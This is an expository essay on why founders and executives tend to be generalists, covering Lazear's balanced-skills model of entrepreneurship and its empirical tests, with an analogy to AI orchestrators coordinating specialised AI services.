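# Entrepreneurs and Executives as Generalist Coordinators of Specialists, and What This Implies for AI Services

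## What is a generalist, and what does the person who coordinates specialists do?

Division of labour means splitting a piece of work into parts and giving each part to people who do little else. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, a leading English textbook first published in 1890, held that an efficient industry must above all keep everyone at work that suits their abilities and training. He left the people who arrange the whole and carry its risk for later chapters. These coordinators divide work among specialists, choose the specialists and combine what they produce. The coordinator is usually a founder in a young company and the chief executive in an established one.

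Economists report that founders tend to have an even spread of skills, and that chief executives tend to be capable people with varied careers. Some AI models now also work as coordinators, splitting a task, passing the parts to other models or tools, and combining the results. If coordinating specialists calls for a particular kind of person, it may also call for a particular kind of AI system.

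### The coordinator's job in one firm

A hypothetical company makes a skin patch for measuring blood sugar. Its chemists develop the coating that reacts with glucose. Its engineers design the sensor, the battery and the casing. Its lawyers file patents and prepare the application to the regulator, and its salespeople negotiate with hospitals and insurers. Each is a specialist, a person with deep competence in one field and little in others. Few could judge whether a colleague from another department had done a good job.

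The founder chose the product before any of the specialists started. That choice drew on all four fields, because the patch had to work, survive manufacturing, satisfy the regulator and find a buyer. Then she divided the work, which took judgment. For example, either the chemists or the engineers could be responsible for the glue that holds the patch to the skin, and patches may fall off if each group thinks the glue is the other's job. She also picked the people, which meant telling a good regulatory lawyer from one who only spoke well, without being a lawyer herself.

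The founder then has to resolve conflicts between the specialists. Suppose the chemists find that a thicker coating makes the patch last fourteen days instead of ten. The engineers object that it slows the reading. The lawyers point out that the clinical trial used the thin coating, so a change may mean repeating part of the trial. The sellers have already told two hospitals to expect fourteen days. Each group is right about its own field, but none has the expertise to settle the question alone. The founder has to weigh a slower sensor and a possible delay in approval against annoyed customers, and decide. Finally, she combines the specialists' work so that the label, patent and price all match the device.

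Founders and chief executives do slightly different shares of the coordinating. Edward Lazear's working paper *Entrepreneurship* (2002) counts as an entrepreneur anyone who agrees with the statement "I am among those who initially established the business." Lazear observes that these people usually conceive the basic product, hire the first team and find at least some of the early money. He excludes the handyman who works alone and has nobody to coordinate. A chief executive who arrives later inherits a product, a staff and a way of dividing the work, though Lazear allows that an executive who "reinvents" a company does something close to founding one. A later draft (Lazear 2003) defines entrepreneurship itself as "team-building and assembling resources", which is nearly a definition of coordination.

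Marshall thought the head of a manufacturing firm needed a "twofold ability" because the job combined two roles. As merchant and organiser of production, the head has to forecast demand, spot openings, judge risks, and understand the materials and machinery of the trade. As employer, the same person has to choose assistants well, trust them, and keep "order and unity in the main plan of the business". Marshall thought very few people could do all of this to a high standard, and that hardly any two employers owed their success to the same mix of strengths.

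Marshall's examples from the building trade differ on how much of the specialists' own knowledge a coordinator needs. A private person who puts up a house without a master builder has to hire every workman separately, buy materials from many sellers, and waste a good deal of time "testing and directing their work by his imperfect knowledge". A capitalist who lays out a new suburb may also know little about building, but this is hardly a problem for him. He uses his own judgment of which houses people will want, employs architects and surveyors to draw the plans, and contracts with professional builders to carry them out. Marshall found the same pattern among Manchester warehousemen, who studied fashion, raw materials, the money market and politics, hired designers where they needed them, and contracted with manufacturers to make the cloth.

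A likely explanation is that the speculator buys finished work from firms that take responsibility for it, while the private builder has to judge the work while it is being done. The founder of the patch company is more like the private builder, because nobody will yet sell her a working coating at a fixed price.

### Three things that "generalist" can mean

A generalist is a person or system that is competent in many fields but not necessarily the best in any. People also use the word more loosely, and research on founders and executives has applied it to properties that need not occur together.

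One kind of generalist is a person with balanced skills, someone roughly equally good at the several skills a business needs. Lazear illustrates this with two college applicants who both score 1200 on the SAT, the American admissions test. One scores 600 in math and 600 in verbal, while the other scores 800 and 400. Lazear's theory predicts that the first is more likely to become a founder because of this balance, not because of greater overall ability.

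A generalist can also be someone with a varied career. Lazear counts the roles a person has held rather than the employers, so someone who moves from marketing to finance inside one firm has two roles, and someone who does the same job at five firms has one.

General ability is the overall level of talent that helps in most tasks. Marshall gave an early account of it in his chapter on industrial training, where he listed qualities that employers want in every occupation: keeping many things in mind at once, having everything ready, acting promptly when something goes wrong, adjusting quickly to changes in the work, and being steady and trustworthy. He used "general ability" to mean these faculties together with the general knowledge and intelligence that he called "the common property of all the higher grades of industry". Specialised ability meant manual dexterity and knowledge of a particular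 trade's materials and processes. He thought specialised ability was becoming less important as machines took over handwork, and that a skilled artisan could often change trades without great loss, much as a good cricketer soon learns to play tennis well.

Marshall also applied the distinction to business. He wrote that someone who grows up around the head of a firm picks up some knowledge that is useful only in that trade, more that is useful in allied trades, and habits of judgment, enterprise and caution that go a long way towards fitting him to manage almost any trade. He thought that higher grades of business ability had more varied uses, and concluded that able business people move easily out of crowded trades into promising ones. He based all of this on observing Victorian industry, without measurement. The chapter on training also contains generalisations about "backward races" that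 should not be treated as evidence, but the distinction does not depend on them.

Two invented people show that the three properties need not occur in the same person. Ruth has run the office of a small hospital-supply firm for fifteen years. In that one job she has read contracts, handled complaints about faulty equipment, learned enough chemistry to answer questions about storage, and taken orders. She scores 50 out of 100 in each of chemistry, engineering, law and selling. Daniel is a chemist at a large manufacturer that has moved him every few years, from the laboratory to the plant, then to the patent department and the sales office. He is quick, and he scores 95 in chemistry, 60 in engineering, 55 in law and 55 in selling.

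Ruth has balanced skills and ordinary ability, and has held only one role. Daniel has had a varied career and scores higher than Ruth in every field, but his skills are much less balanced, with a gap of 40 points between his best and worst subjects. Variety and ability do not depend on each other either. Daniel might have reached the same scores by reading widely without ever leaving the laboratory, and Ruth might have worked in all the same departments as Daniel without improving on her scores of 50.

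If a score of 50 counts as usable, both of them are generalists. Daniel's 95 in chemistry doesn't make his 55 in law any less usable. A coordinator who needs to know enough about each field to hire well must have some minimum score in every field. A much higher score in one field does no harm, unless Daniel could earn more as a chemist and leaves to do that.

Research can go wrong here because the easiest property to measure is often not the one in the theory. The abstract of Lazear (2005) refers to "balanced skills" in the theory but "varied work and educational backgrounds" in the data, which come from Stanford business school alumni. A long list of past roles is decent evidence of balanced skills only if people learn something in each role. Research on chief executives uses a more misleading measure, the "general ability index", which records how varied an executive's career has been rather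 than how talented the executive is, so Ruth's tour of the departments would raise her score.

Founders come from both ends of the ability scale, which is part of why Lazear looked to a balance of skills to explain who becomes an entrepreneur. He compares the owner of a small dry-cleaning shop with a customer, an executive who earns half a million dollars a year. The dry-cleaner is the entrepreneur and the executive is an employee, though the executive would probably do better on any sensible test of ability. But the opposite idea, that people found companies because they have no better option, does not fit John D. Rockefeller or Bill Gates.

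### AI services and general agents

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded kind of task on request. The term comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which describes services as "tasks performed to serve a client". His standard example is translation, in which the service takes text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. The client may be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, one part may supply another with a description of the road. Comprehensive AI services is Drexler's name for a future in which many such services together can do any task, including building new services, with no single general agent among them. Some of the services would only select and coordinate others.

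A general agent is a single system that is competent across most fields and also pursues goals over long periods on its own initiative. A system can have one of these properties without the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems on four separate scales: autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction), efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It profiles AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which works towards a win through a whole game without human guidance but can do nothing else. It also profiles ChatGPT-3.5, which, used as a plain chatbot, answers questions on law, chemistry or cookery and then does nothing until the next message arrives. The usual phrase "general-purpose AI" refers only to breadth. The Australian Government's page on the *International AI safety report 2025* describes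 it as systems that can do many different tasks, with no mention of goals.

The word "agent" is much less settled. Among the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, one from 1995 covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Another, from 1997, requires a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which would exclude most current AI products. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Their survey describes agents along five dimensions, which include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour but not breadth of competence. The same AI service can therefore be an agent under one definition and a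 tool under another.

Many current coordinators of AI services are orchestrators, AI models that split a task, assign the parts to other models or tools, and combine the results. The orchestrator is usually a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Drexler (2025) writes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that "generality itself becomes a specialty", and cites Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which one language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This arrangement resembles the patch company.

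An economy of AI services may not need a general agent at the top, even if firms need a generalist there. A founder has both the broad knowledge and the goals of a general agent, since she knows something about every field and wants the product to exist. Firms can divide these between different people. In the joint-stock companies that Marshall described, the shareholders put up the capital and carried the risk, the directors brought general knowledge and judgment to broad questions of policy, and salaried managers ran the business. Marshall also saw that the head of a private firm can find out when a subordinate takes bribes from suppliers or promotes an incompetent cousin, while most shareholders cannot, because they do not know the business. People who set goals for a broadly competent orchestrator would be in something like the shareholders' position.

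The inference from firms to AI holds only if three things are true. Firms must gain from having a generalist at the top, in some definite sense of the word. That gain must come from the work of coordinating, not from something peculiar to humans, such as the years it takes a person to learn a second profession. And broad competence must bring long-term goals with it. If any of these conditions fails, an AI economy might still end up with a general agent in charge, simply because somebody built one and put it there.

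## Why would a founder need balanced skills when an employee does not?

An employee can earn a living from one skill. A chemist's salary does not fall because she cannot read a contract, since somebody else in the company reads it. Lazear, an economist at Stanford, argued that a new firm needs several skills at once, and that the founder's weakest skill limits what the founder's other skills can earn. He set out a model of this in 2002, redrafted it twice in 2003 and published it in 2005. *Human Capital and Entrepreneurship* (Simões, 2019), a short encyclopedia entry, reduces the published version to the same two income rules as the drafts.

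### The two income rules

Suppose that work draws on two skills, x₁ and x₂, and that each skill has a score equal to the wage it would earn. In Lazear's model, an employee earns the higher of the two scores. A founder earns the lower one, multiplied by a number called λ (lambda):

employee's income = max(x₁, x₂)

founder's income = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

A person founds a firm when they would earn more as a founder than as an employee, which happens whenever their stronger skill is less than λ times their weaker one.

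Suppose λ = 1.5 and two people are each considering starting a company that makes and sells a chemical product. Nora scores 10 in chemistry and 4 in selling. She would earn 10 as an employee but only 6 as a founder (1.5 × 4), so she takes a job. Sam scores 8 in chemistry and 7 in selling. He would earn 8 as an employee and 10.5 as a founder (1.5 × 7), so he starts the company.

If the product also needs regulatory approval and Sam scores 3 in law, his income as a founder falls to 4.5 because the firm now depends on something he does badly. He takes the job that pays 8 instead. He is as good at chemistry and selling as before, and an employer would pay him the same.

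By the same arithmetic, Ruth, the office manager who scores 50 in all four fields, would earn 75 as a founder and 50 as an employee. Daniel, the chemist who scores 95 in chemistry and 55 to 60 in the rest, would earn 82.5 as a founder and 95 as an employee. He would earn more than Ruth from running a firm, but he stays in the laboratory because he earns even more there. The model therefore explains who chooses to found a firm, and someone with uneven skills could still be the better founder if their lowest score is high enough.

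### What λ is and how the market sets it

λ converts a founder's weaker skill into profit. Lazear calls it the market value of entrepreneurial talent, and the later of the 2003 drafts gives it an exact meaning: the firm's profit divided by the wage that the founder's weaker skill would earn. Sam's firm makes 10.5 and his selling would earn 7 in a job, so λ is 1.5.

λ depends partly on technology. It is low where an owner cannot easily check what employees do, and there, as Lazear puts it, "if you want it done, you'd better do it yourself." It is high where one skilled manager can direct a large staff. Lazear also allows that λ may be higher for creative people, but he sets this aside because the data do not show who is creative.

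Supply and demand determine λ. Suppose the economy has room for a fixed number of firms, each with one founder. If λ were 1, nobody would found a firm, since the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed the larger. If λ were very large, almost everybody would. At some value in between, the number of willing founders equals the number of firms. When founders are scarce, λ rises, and the higher reward draws in people who are slightly less balanced.

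Åstebro and Thompson (2009), in *Entrepreneurs*, work out this value for a simple case. They assume that each skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two skills are unrelated. Then λ = 1/(1 − µ), where µ is the share of people who found firms. If a third of people are founders, λ is 1.5. If only a tenth are, λ is about 1.11, so Sam's firm would bring him 7.8 and he would keep his job. When few people found firms, only those with closely matched skills do so.

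The share of people who become founders depends heavily on how skills are distributed. Lazear's 2002 paper simulates 10,000 people whose two skills follow bell curves centred on zero, and with λ set at 3, about 14 per cent of them became founders. With Åstebro and Thompson's even spread of skills, the same λ would produce two thirds. The bell curves produce fewer founders because they give most people at least one negative skill, and in this model nobody with a negative skill starts a firm.

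### What follows from the model

For a given total of skill, founding is most attractive when the skills are evenly split. With λ still at 1.5 and a total of 14 points, someone with 7 and 7 earns 10.5 as a founder and 7 as an employee. Someone with 8 and 6 earns 9 as a founder and 8 as an employee. Someone with 9 and 5 would earn 7.5 as a founder and 9 as an employee, so that person takes a job.

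The overall level of skill doesn't affect the choice, because doubling both of a person's scores doubles what they would earn as a founder and as an employee. The model can therefore describe a dry-cleaner as well as Rockefeller. The 2002 paper also predicts that the very highest earners should all be founders. If nobody can score above some maximum, no employee can earn more than that maximum, but a founder who is near it in both skills can earn almost λ times as much.

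Fields should also differ in how many founders they produce. Someone who understands complicated insurance policies is probably good at accounting too, so Lazear expects many small insurance agencies run by owners who know insurance. Artistic talent and business skill rarely go together, so he expects most artists to work under someone else's management rather than run their own studios. He proves more generally in an appendix that the supply of founders rises with the correlation between the skills a business needs.

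Requiring founders to have another, unrelated skill reduces their supply, because the condition on the first two skills still has to hold and the third has limits of its own. Sam scores 8 and 7 on the first two. If he scored below about 5.3 in law, founding a firm would pay him less than a job, and if he scored above 10.5, he would earn more by practising law. If scores in law ran evenly from 0 to 10, a little under half of the people with Sam's other two skills would still found firms. Lazear concluded that founders should become rarer as production grows more complicated, and that the remaining ones should earn a larger premium. The pay gap between a Silicon Valley founder and the staff should therefore be wider than the gap between a nineteenth-century farmer and the hired hands.

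The last prediction is that training raises an employee's income only if it improves the skill that earns the wage, and a founder's only if it improves the weaker skill. Suppose a year of courses raises any skill by one point and costs 1.2 in lost income. In the two-skill version, Sam would earn 1.5 more from another point in selling and nothing more from another point in chemistry. Nora would earn 1 more from a point in chemistry, which is less than the courses cost, and nothing more from a point in selling, so she skips the courses unless they get cheaper.

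Lazear's account is less clear about what happens once Sam reaches 8 in both skills. He writes as though a founder will keep raising both skills as long as each costs less than λ. But at that stage a point in one skill is worthless without a point in the other, so the two points together have to cost less than λ. Sam would stop, because the pair costs 2.4 and the gain is 1.5. Even with this correction, the main prediction is still that people who plan to found firms will study their weak subjects and take jobs outside their specialty. Lazear could check this against the course records and job histories of Stanford alumni.

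### Why not hire the missing skill?

Sam, who struggles with the law, could simply hire a lawyer. Employees can ignore their weak skills because colleagues cover for them, and it is not clear why a founder's colleagues could not do the same. In *A primer in Entrepreneurship*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Zurich, Kaiser (2014) says the model implicitly assumes that one person has to perform all the tasks.

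Lazear writes that founders who do not do a job themselves "must know enough about a field to hire specialists intelligently". Elsewhere he says that a founder has to be "sufficiently well-versed in a variety of fields to judge the quality of applicants", and Åstebro and Thompson quote nearly the same words from his 2005 article. On this account, Sam can hire a lawyer but cannot tell whether the lawyer is good, and the founder of the glucose-patch company had the same problem.

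The reply is plausible, but Lazear's equations contain no applicants or interviews, and nobody in them makes a bad hire. The later 2003 draft derives the founder's income from a production function, a formula for a firm's output:

output = Q(min(y₁, y₂)) × f(Y₁, Y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the founder's own skills, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each skill that the firm employs at market wages. Hiring more of either skill cannot raise Q, which depends only on the founder's weaker skill and multiplies everyone else's work.

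Lazear then assumes constant returns to scale, so multiplying the founder's weaker skill and the hired staff by the same factor multiplies output by that factor. He also assumes symmetry, meaning that the two skills play interchangeable parts in production and in the population. Under these assumptions, a founder whose weaker skill is 7 employs 1.75 times as much of each kind of labour as one whose weaker skill is 4, and makes 1.75 times the profit, so the formula reduces to λ × min(x₁, x₂). The derivation explains why profit is proportional to the weaker skill once Q includes it, but the reason for including it is still the remark about judging applicants.

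Suppose a firm needs a good chemist and a good lawyer, and a founder who knows nothing about a field picks a good applicant half the time. A founder who is an expert in chemistry but knows no law always picks a good chemist, so both hires are good 50 per cent of the time. A founder who knows something about each field and picks well three times in four gets both right about 56 per cent of the time. Balance helps because one good hire is worth more when the other is good too, but the advantage is small, so that remark supports a much weaker need for balance than the minimum does.

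In a footnote to the first of the 2003 drafts, Lazear calls the contrast between max and min "extreme" and says that any process would fit the intuition if skills reinforce each other for founders and can replace each other for specialists. A milder rule of this sort pays the founder λ times the geometric mean, which for two skills is the square root of their product. Under this rule, Nora would earn about 9.5 as a founder, still less than her salary of 10, and Sam would earn 11.2. The person with 9 and 5, who took a job under the original rule, would now found a firm. Sam's weakness in law would also no longer keep him out, because the geometric mean of 8, 7 and 3 is about 5.5, which gives him 8.3 as a founder against a salary of 8.

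The better supported part of the theory is the claim that founders tend to have balanced skills, which can hold even if a founder's earnings don't depend solely on their weakest skill. The stronger claim, that one bad skill disqualifies a person however good the others are, comes from assuming that they do.

### If a founder could buy skills at a known quality

Suppose an agency tested lawyers, chemists and salespeople and guaranteed their scores. A founder would no longer need to know any law to hire a good lawyer. If founders used their skills only to judge applicants, Q would then be the same for everyone, and anybody could run an equally profitable firm.

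Suppose such a firm makes a profit of 9. Sam leaves his job paying 8 to start one, and Nora keeps hers paying 10, just as before. But somebody with 8 in chemistry and 1 in selling would now leave as readily as Sam, because the weaker skill no longer affects what a founder earns. Balance no longer matters in the model, and the people who found firms are those who earn the least as employees. This is close to the idea of entrepreneurship as a last resort, which Lazear rejected at the outset.

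Under Kaiser's reading, where the founder does the work in person, guaranteed quality has a different effect. Suppose the founder can buy extra points of the weaker skill at the going wage of 1 per point. Each point adds 1.5 to income until the two skills are level, so it pays to buy the whole shortfall. Nora buys 6 points of selling, and her firm earns 15, which leaves her 9 after paying for them, still less than her salary. Sam buys 1 point and is left with 11. The person with 9 and 5 buys 4 points and is left with 9.5, which is enough to make founding worthwhile.

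A founder's weaker skill now has to be at least half of the stronger one, down from two thirds. More people now want to found firms than there are firms to found, so λ falls. If the number of firms stays fixed, the same people become founders but earn less, because both versions of the rule rank people by the ratio of their weaker skill to their stronger one. Balance matters here because a founder who does the work can use both skills, while an employee is paid for one. This reason has nothing to do with coordinating specialists.

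The case for a generalist coordinator therefore depends on how hard it is for an outsider to judge specialists. Judging them is easier in trades with examinations, published track records or guarantees than in trades where a customer learns the quality of the work years later or never.

A field experiment in Nigeria tested whether small firms can buy the skills their owners lack. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared four remedies for firms short of finance and marketing skills. Some owners received training, which Lazear's model recommends for a founder with a weak skill, and others received consulting. The remaining two programmes linked firms to workers they could hire or to professionals who would do the tasks for them. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' randomised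 experiments, hiring and outsourcing both did better than training, and at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Firms in these two programmes had better digital marketing, innovated more, and grew faster in sales and profits over two years. In an interview for the McCombs School of Business' *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit?*, Anderson concluded that founders who want rapid growth cannot remain jacks of all trades.

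This counts against the strict version of the model, in which a founder's ignorance of marketing limits the firm no matter whom it employs. It is weaker evidence against the remark about judging applicants, because the programme put firms in touch with specialists, and an owner who knows no marketing may go wrong in finding them. The firms also already existed, so the experiment cannot show who would have started one.

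### Other reasons why balanced people might found firms

Some people may become founders because they like variety. In the alternative model that Åstebro and Thompson propose, a founder earns λ times the average of the two skills, so a strong skill makes up for a weak one. They argue that λ settles at 1 if some people get variety by switching jobs instead. Sam would then earn 7.5 as a founder, half a point less than his salary, and Nora would earn 7, which is 3 points less than hers. If each valued a varied working life at 1 point, Sam would found a firm and Nora would not.

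In the taste-for-variety model, the more balanced person also becomes the founder, even though the firm does not need balance. Founders in this model earn less than employees because they accept lower earnings to do work they enjoy. Under Lazear's rules, with the evenly spread skills described earlier, founders earn more than employees on average, about 0.83 against 0.67 when λ is 1.5.

Breadth can also be valuable as an option, because it lets a person choose later, when they know more. Lazear's model leaves this out. Everything in it is certain, and Simões lists among its assumptions that people choose between a job and a firm at a single moment. To add some uncertainty, suppose that next year one of the two skills will sell for 1.5 times its usual price and the other for half, with each equally likely to be the one that rises.

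If Nora can wait and then use whichever skill pays better, she earns 15 when chemistry is up and 6 when selling is up, since her 4 points of selling are then worth slightly more than her 10 points of chemistry. Her average is 10.5, only half a point above what she would expect from committing to chemistry today. Sam, who is balanced, again gains far more from flexibility. He would earn 12 or 10.5, an average of 11.25, which is 3.25 above his usual 8.

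Under Lazear's rule, Sam's score of 3 in law put him out of business because the firm required law. If skills are options, the weak score does him no harm because he can leave law unused. Hiring does not replace the option. When selling becomes scarce, a firm that has to hire a salesperson pays the new, higher price, while Sam already has the skill.

However, an employee who can move between departments has the same option. Founders would benefit more from it only if they had to change direction more often than employees do, which is likely in a young firm but is a separate claim. The option also doesn't depend on managing other people, so it would be worth just as much to the self-employed handyman whom Lazear excluded from his definition of an entrepreneur.

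## Do the data support the jack-of-all-trades theory?

Economists can't observe the skill scores in Lazear's model, so most who test it instead count the roles, jobs or fields of study in a person's past and check whether people with more varied pasts are more likely to found firms. Fewer study how well founders with varied pasts do.

### The Stanford alumni

In the late 1990s, Stanford's business school asked all its past graduates for their job histories, and about 40 per cent replied, roughly 5,000 people. They could list up to five roles with each employer. Lazear treated each stay with an employer as one observation, which gave about 27,000 observations. The respondent was a founder in 6.6 per cent of these observations, and about 24 per cent of respondents had founded at least one firm.

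His main measure was the number of roles someone had held before a given job began. In the 2002 paper, Lazear found that 3 per cent of jobs were founders' jobs when the person had held fewer than three earlier roles, 10 per cent when the person had held 3 to 16, and 29 per cent when the person had held more. These raw figures overstate the effect. Anyone with seventeen past roles has usually been working for a long time, and the graduates founded more firms as their careers went on. In the later of the 2003 drafts, Lazear compared people who had worked for similar lengths of time, and split each group at its median number of roles:

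| Years of work so far | Founders among those with fewer roles | Founders among those with more roles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 4 to 8 | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| 9 to 13 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| 14 to 19 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| 20 to 29 | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| 30 or more | 14.5% | 18.7% |

People with more roles founded more firms at every career stage, but the ratio fell from about two to one early on to about 1.3 to one at the end, and the gap in the 14-to-19 row could be chance. With years of work held constant, 3.4 extra roles (one standard deviation) raised the chance that a given job was a founder's job by 1.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the average chance. The 2002 equations, which left out years of work, put the effect at one percentage point per role, but still explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in who was a founder at a given time.

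Founders may also list more roles simply because founding a firm involves so many. Lazear found an average of 2.4 roles in jobs as a founder, against 1.2 in other jobs. When he counted each founding as only one role, the estimated effect of the number of roles on whether someone ever founded a firm fell by nearly half, but it remained clear. The original count predicted who became a senior general manager about as well as it predicted who founded a firm.

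The results on courses are weaker. Lazear had transcripts for almost 2,000 of the alumni, and measured how lopsided each student's choices were by subtracting the average number of courses per field from the number in the student's most-studied field. *Edward Lazear*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary for general readers, gives the example of someone who takes eight classes in finance and an average of three in each of four other areas. This student would score 4 if those were the only fields. Founders averaged 2.36 and everyone else 2.51, a difference of about a seventh of a course. Students who scored one standard deviation higher were roughly 2 percentage points less likely to become founders, compared with a base rate of 17 per cent.

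In the 2002 paper, Lazear himself called this support "weak", and the effect was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the number of entrepreneurship classes. He also tested the gap between a student's grade averages in their best and worst fields, which is closer to the model's idea of balance than any count of roles. This gap had no detectable effect.

A count of roles can rank people in the wrong order. Ruth, the office manager with four equal scores, would count as having held one role, and Daniel, the chemist whose employer moved him around, as having held four. The Stanford measure would rank Daniel as the more likely founder, but in the model he stays in the laboratory. The sample is also narrow because everyone in it had already chosen a general business degree, which excludes chemists who never attended business school. Alumni who had started firms may also have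 been more likely to reply.

Lazear also looked outside Stanford, at 2,396 owners of incorporated businesses in an American government survey from March 2002. About a third were executives or managers, and only about 2 per cent were engineers, mathematicians or computer specialists. But owners are likely to call themselves managers whatever they did before. Lazear responds that the owners were mostly in construction, retail and services, where technical specialists don't usually start firms.

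### What the self-employed in Germany do all day

The first test on German data supported the theory. Wagner (2003), in *Testing Lazear's jack-of-all-trades view of entrepreneurship with German micro data*, concluded that people with competence in many skills were more likely to be self-employed. According to a master's dissertation that surveys the literature, *The Jacks-of-all-trades Theory* (Millan, 2017), Wagner used data on 33,633 people from 1998 and 1999 and counted their earlier occupations and the kinds of professional training they had completed. Both raised the chance of self-employment, though each further kind of training added less. Wagner's later test on people who were starting a firm also supported the theory.

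Lechmann and Schnabel (2012), in *Are the self-employed really jacks-of-all-trades*, pointed out that researchers had tested the theory's prediction but not its premise that founders do more varied work than employees. They used a 2006 survey of 20,000 working Germans, about a tenth of them self-employed. The survey covered 17 tasks, such as quality control, advertising and organising other people's work, and 12 areas of knowledge.

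The data supported the premise, but the differences were modest. On average, the self-employed did 9.6 of the tasks at least sometimes, compared with 8.4 for employees, and needed some knowledge in 8.3 of the areas, compared with 6.7. When Lechmann and Schnabel compared people with similar qualifications and hours in the same professional field, the gaps shrank to about 0.8 tasks and 0.6 areas. They note that the difference in tasks is smaller than one would expect if employees really were specialists doing one or a few things.

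The German answers contradicted the assumption that an entrepreneur need not be an expert in anything. The self-employed said that their work required expert knowledge in 3.5 areas, against 2.5 for employees, and a gap of 0.3 remained after the same adjustments. This weakens the model less than it seems to, because the model's income rule doesn't limit how strong a founder's stronger skill can be. The answers do rule out the idea that founders are passable at everything and outstanding at nothing. However, they are people's own descriptions of their work, and an owner may rate as expert some knowledge that a specialist would call basic.

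Career histories support the theory less well. Germans who had changed profession more than five times were 6.3 percentage points more likely to be self-employed than those who had never changed. But when Lechmann and Schnabel separated the self-employed who worked alone from those with employees, they found this pattern almost entirely among those working alone. Only people with more than five changes were noticeably more likely to be owners with employees, by 2.5 points. The number of kinds of professional training had no clear relation to either type of self-employment.

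Owners with employees, the coordinators in question here, had the most varied work in the survey, at 10.5 tasks. The German data therefore support the claim that coordinators do varied work, but offer little evidence that varied careers prepare people for it. Lechmann and Schnabel suggest that some people who frequently change profession end up working alone because they cannot get a stable job, while others like variety but do not want responsibility for staff.

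### Does variety make founders, or do restless people change jobs and found firms?

The number of past roles could predict founding because the roles taught people skills that a new firm needs, or because employers give varied work to versatile people, who would have made good founders anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Lazear reasoned that if varied roles merely reveal versatility, the roles held after a given job should predict whether it was a founder's job just as accurately as the roles held before it.

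Lazear found that later roles had less than a quarter of the effect of earlier ones, and concluded that people do learn from the roles. He admits the test is not conclusive, because running a firm may change which roles a person takes on afterwards.

A 2007 study by Silva offers evidence against the theory. It followed 5,173 heads of household in Italy, and there too, people who had held more roles were more likely to be entrepreneurs. But the relationship disappeared when Silva used fixed effects, a method that compares each person only with themselves at other times and so controls for their permanent traits. If holding more roles taught people the skills they lacked, they should have become more likely to found a firm as they added roles, and Silva found no sign that they did.

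Orazem and colleagues (2015) object that this method also removes inborn talent, which they regard as the ultimate driver in Lazear's model. Someone born with even abilities might drift through many jobs and then found a firm, and comparing that person with their younger self would not reveal the role of that talent. Silva's result therefore counts against the idea that people acquire balance by moving between jobs, but leaves open whether balance itself matters. Fixed effects also rely on people who switch between employment and self-employment during the study, and a panel of this size may not include many of them.

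Orazem and colleagues studied about 5,000 graduates of Iowa State University. They jointly modelled how varied each graduate's courses were, how varied their later career was, and whether they started a business, so that hidden traits could affect all three. According to Millan, graduates of more specialised programmes were still less likely to start businesses, and those with more varied work were more likely to.

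One such hidden trait is restlessness, a taste for changing jobs that economists call the hobo syndrome. Åstebro and Thompson published a test of it in 2011 on 830 Canadian inventors. The inventors who had founded firms had more varied work histories, as Lazear would expect. But Lechmann and Schnabel report that a more varied history went with a lower household income, especially among the founders. Under Lazear's rule, an extra skill should not lower a founder's income. The loss does fit Åstebro and Thompson's model, described earlier, in which founders enjoy variety.

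Low income might also be a cause of changing jobs rather than a result. People who do badly in one job have more reason to try another, and after several failures they may try working for themselves. Household income also includes a spouse's earnings. So the Canadian result is awkward for Lazear's theory, but it doesn't show that taste is the explanation.

Lazear had anticipated the objection. He argued that restless people should change employers often, yet among alumni with the same number of roles, those who had stayed longer with each employer were more likely to found a firm. Millan lists research from South Korea and Portugal, and a study of founders in North American venture capital and private equity, that found the opposite. In those studies, people who had changed employers more often were more likely to become entrepreneurs. Both findings could be right, because Lazear compares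 people with equal numbers of roles, and people who change employers usually take on a new role too.

His other reply was that people who like variety would become founders only if founding offered it, which would make entrepreneurship a general occupation. The German survey supports him on that point, but the reply doesn't settle much, because a job can be varied even if a broad background doesn't make anyone better at it.

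Balanced skills may also come from caution. The same Orazem paper cites a study of Dutch graduates by Hsieh, Parker and van Praag, which found that more risk-averse people were more likely to build up balanced skills, and through them more likely to become entrepreneurs. If that is right, the balanced founder hedges, which is almost the reverse of the restless founder, but a survey would record both as having a broad background.

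Some researchers have tried to get round the problem with instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the variation caused by outside circumstances. Falck and Woessmann applied it to 192,118 school students in 28 countries and concluded that a more varied curriculum makes students more inclined to start a business one day. Chen and Hu applied it to 3,026 migrants who had returned to rural China and found that balanced skills made entrepreneurship more likely. The Chinese study is better evidence because it concerns actual businesses. Hyytinen and Ilmakunnas studied intentions and actions separately among 3,000 Finns and found that varied experience raised people's ambition to become entrepreneurs but made them less likely to go on to do so.

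### Do balanced founders do better?

In Lazear's model, a founder's income rises with their weakest skill, so people with balanced skills should earn more as founders as well as being more likely to become founders. Lazear tested the income prediction using the highest income each of 234 Stanford founders had ever reached. Neither the spread of their courses nor the spread of their grades made a detectable difference, and if anything, founders with more lopsided transcripts earned slightly more. Only the year of graduation had a clear effect, since older founders had had longer to build a valuable business.

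The model could explain this result. In it, the people whom imbalance would hurt most as founders take jobs instead, so the founders are all fairly balanced. Detecting the effect of the differences among them would take a large sample, but this one has only 234 people and uses courses as a proxy for skills.

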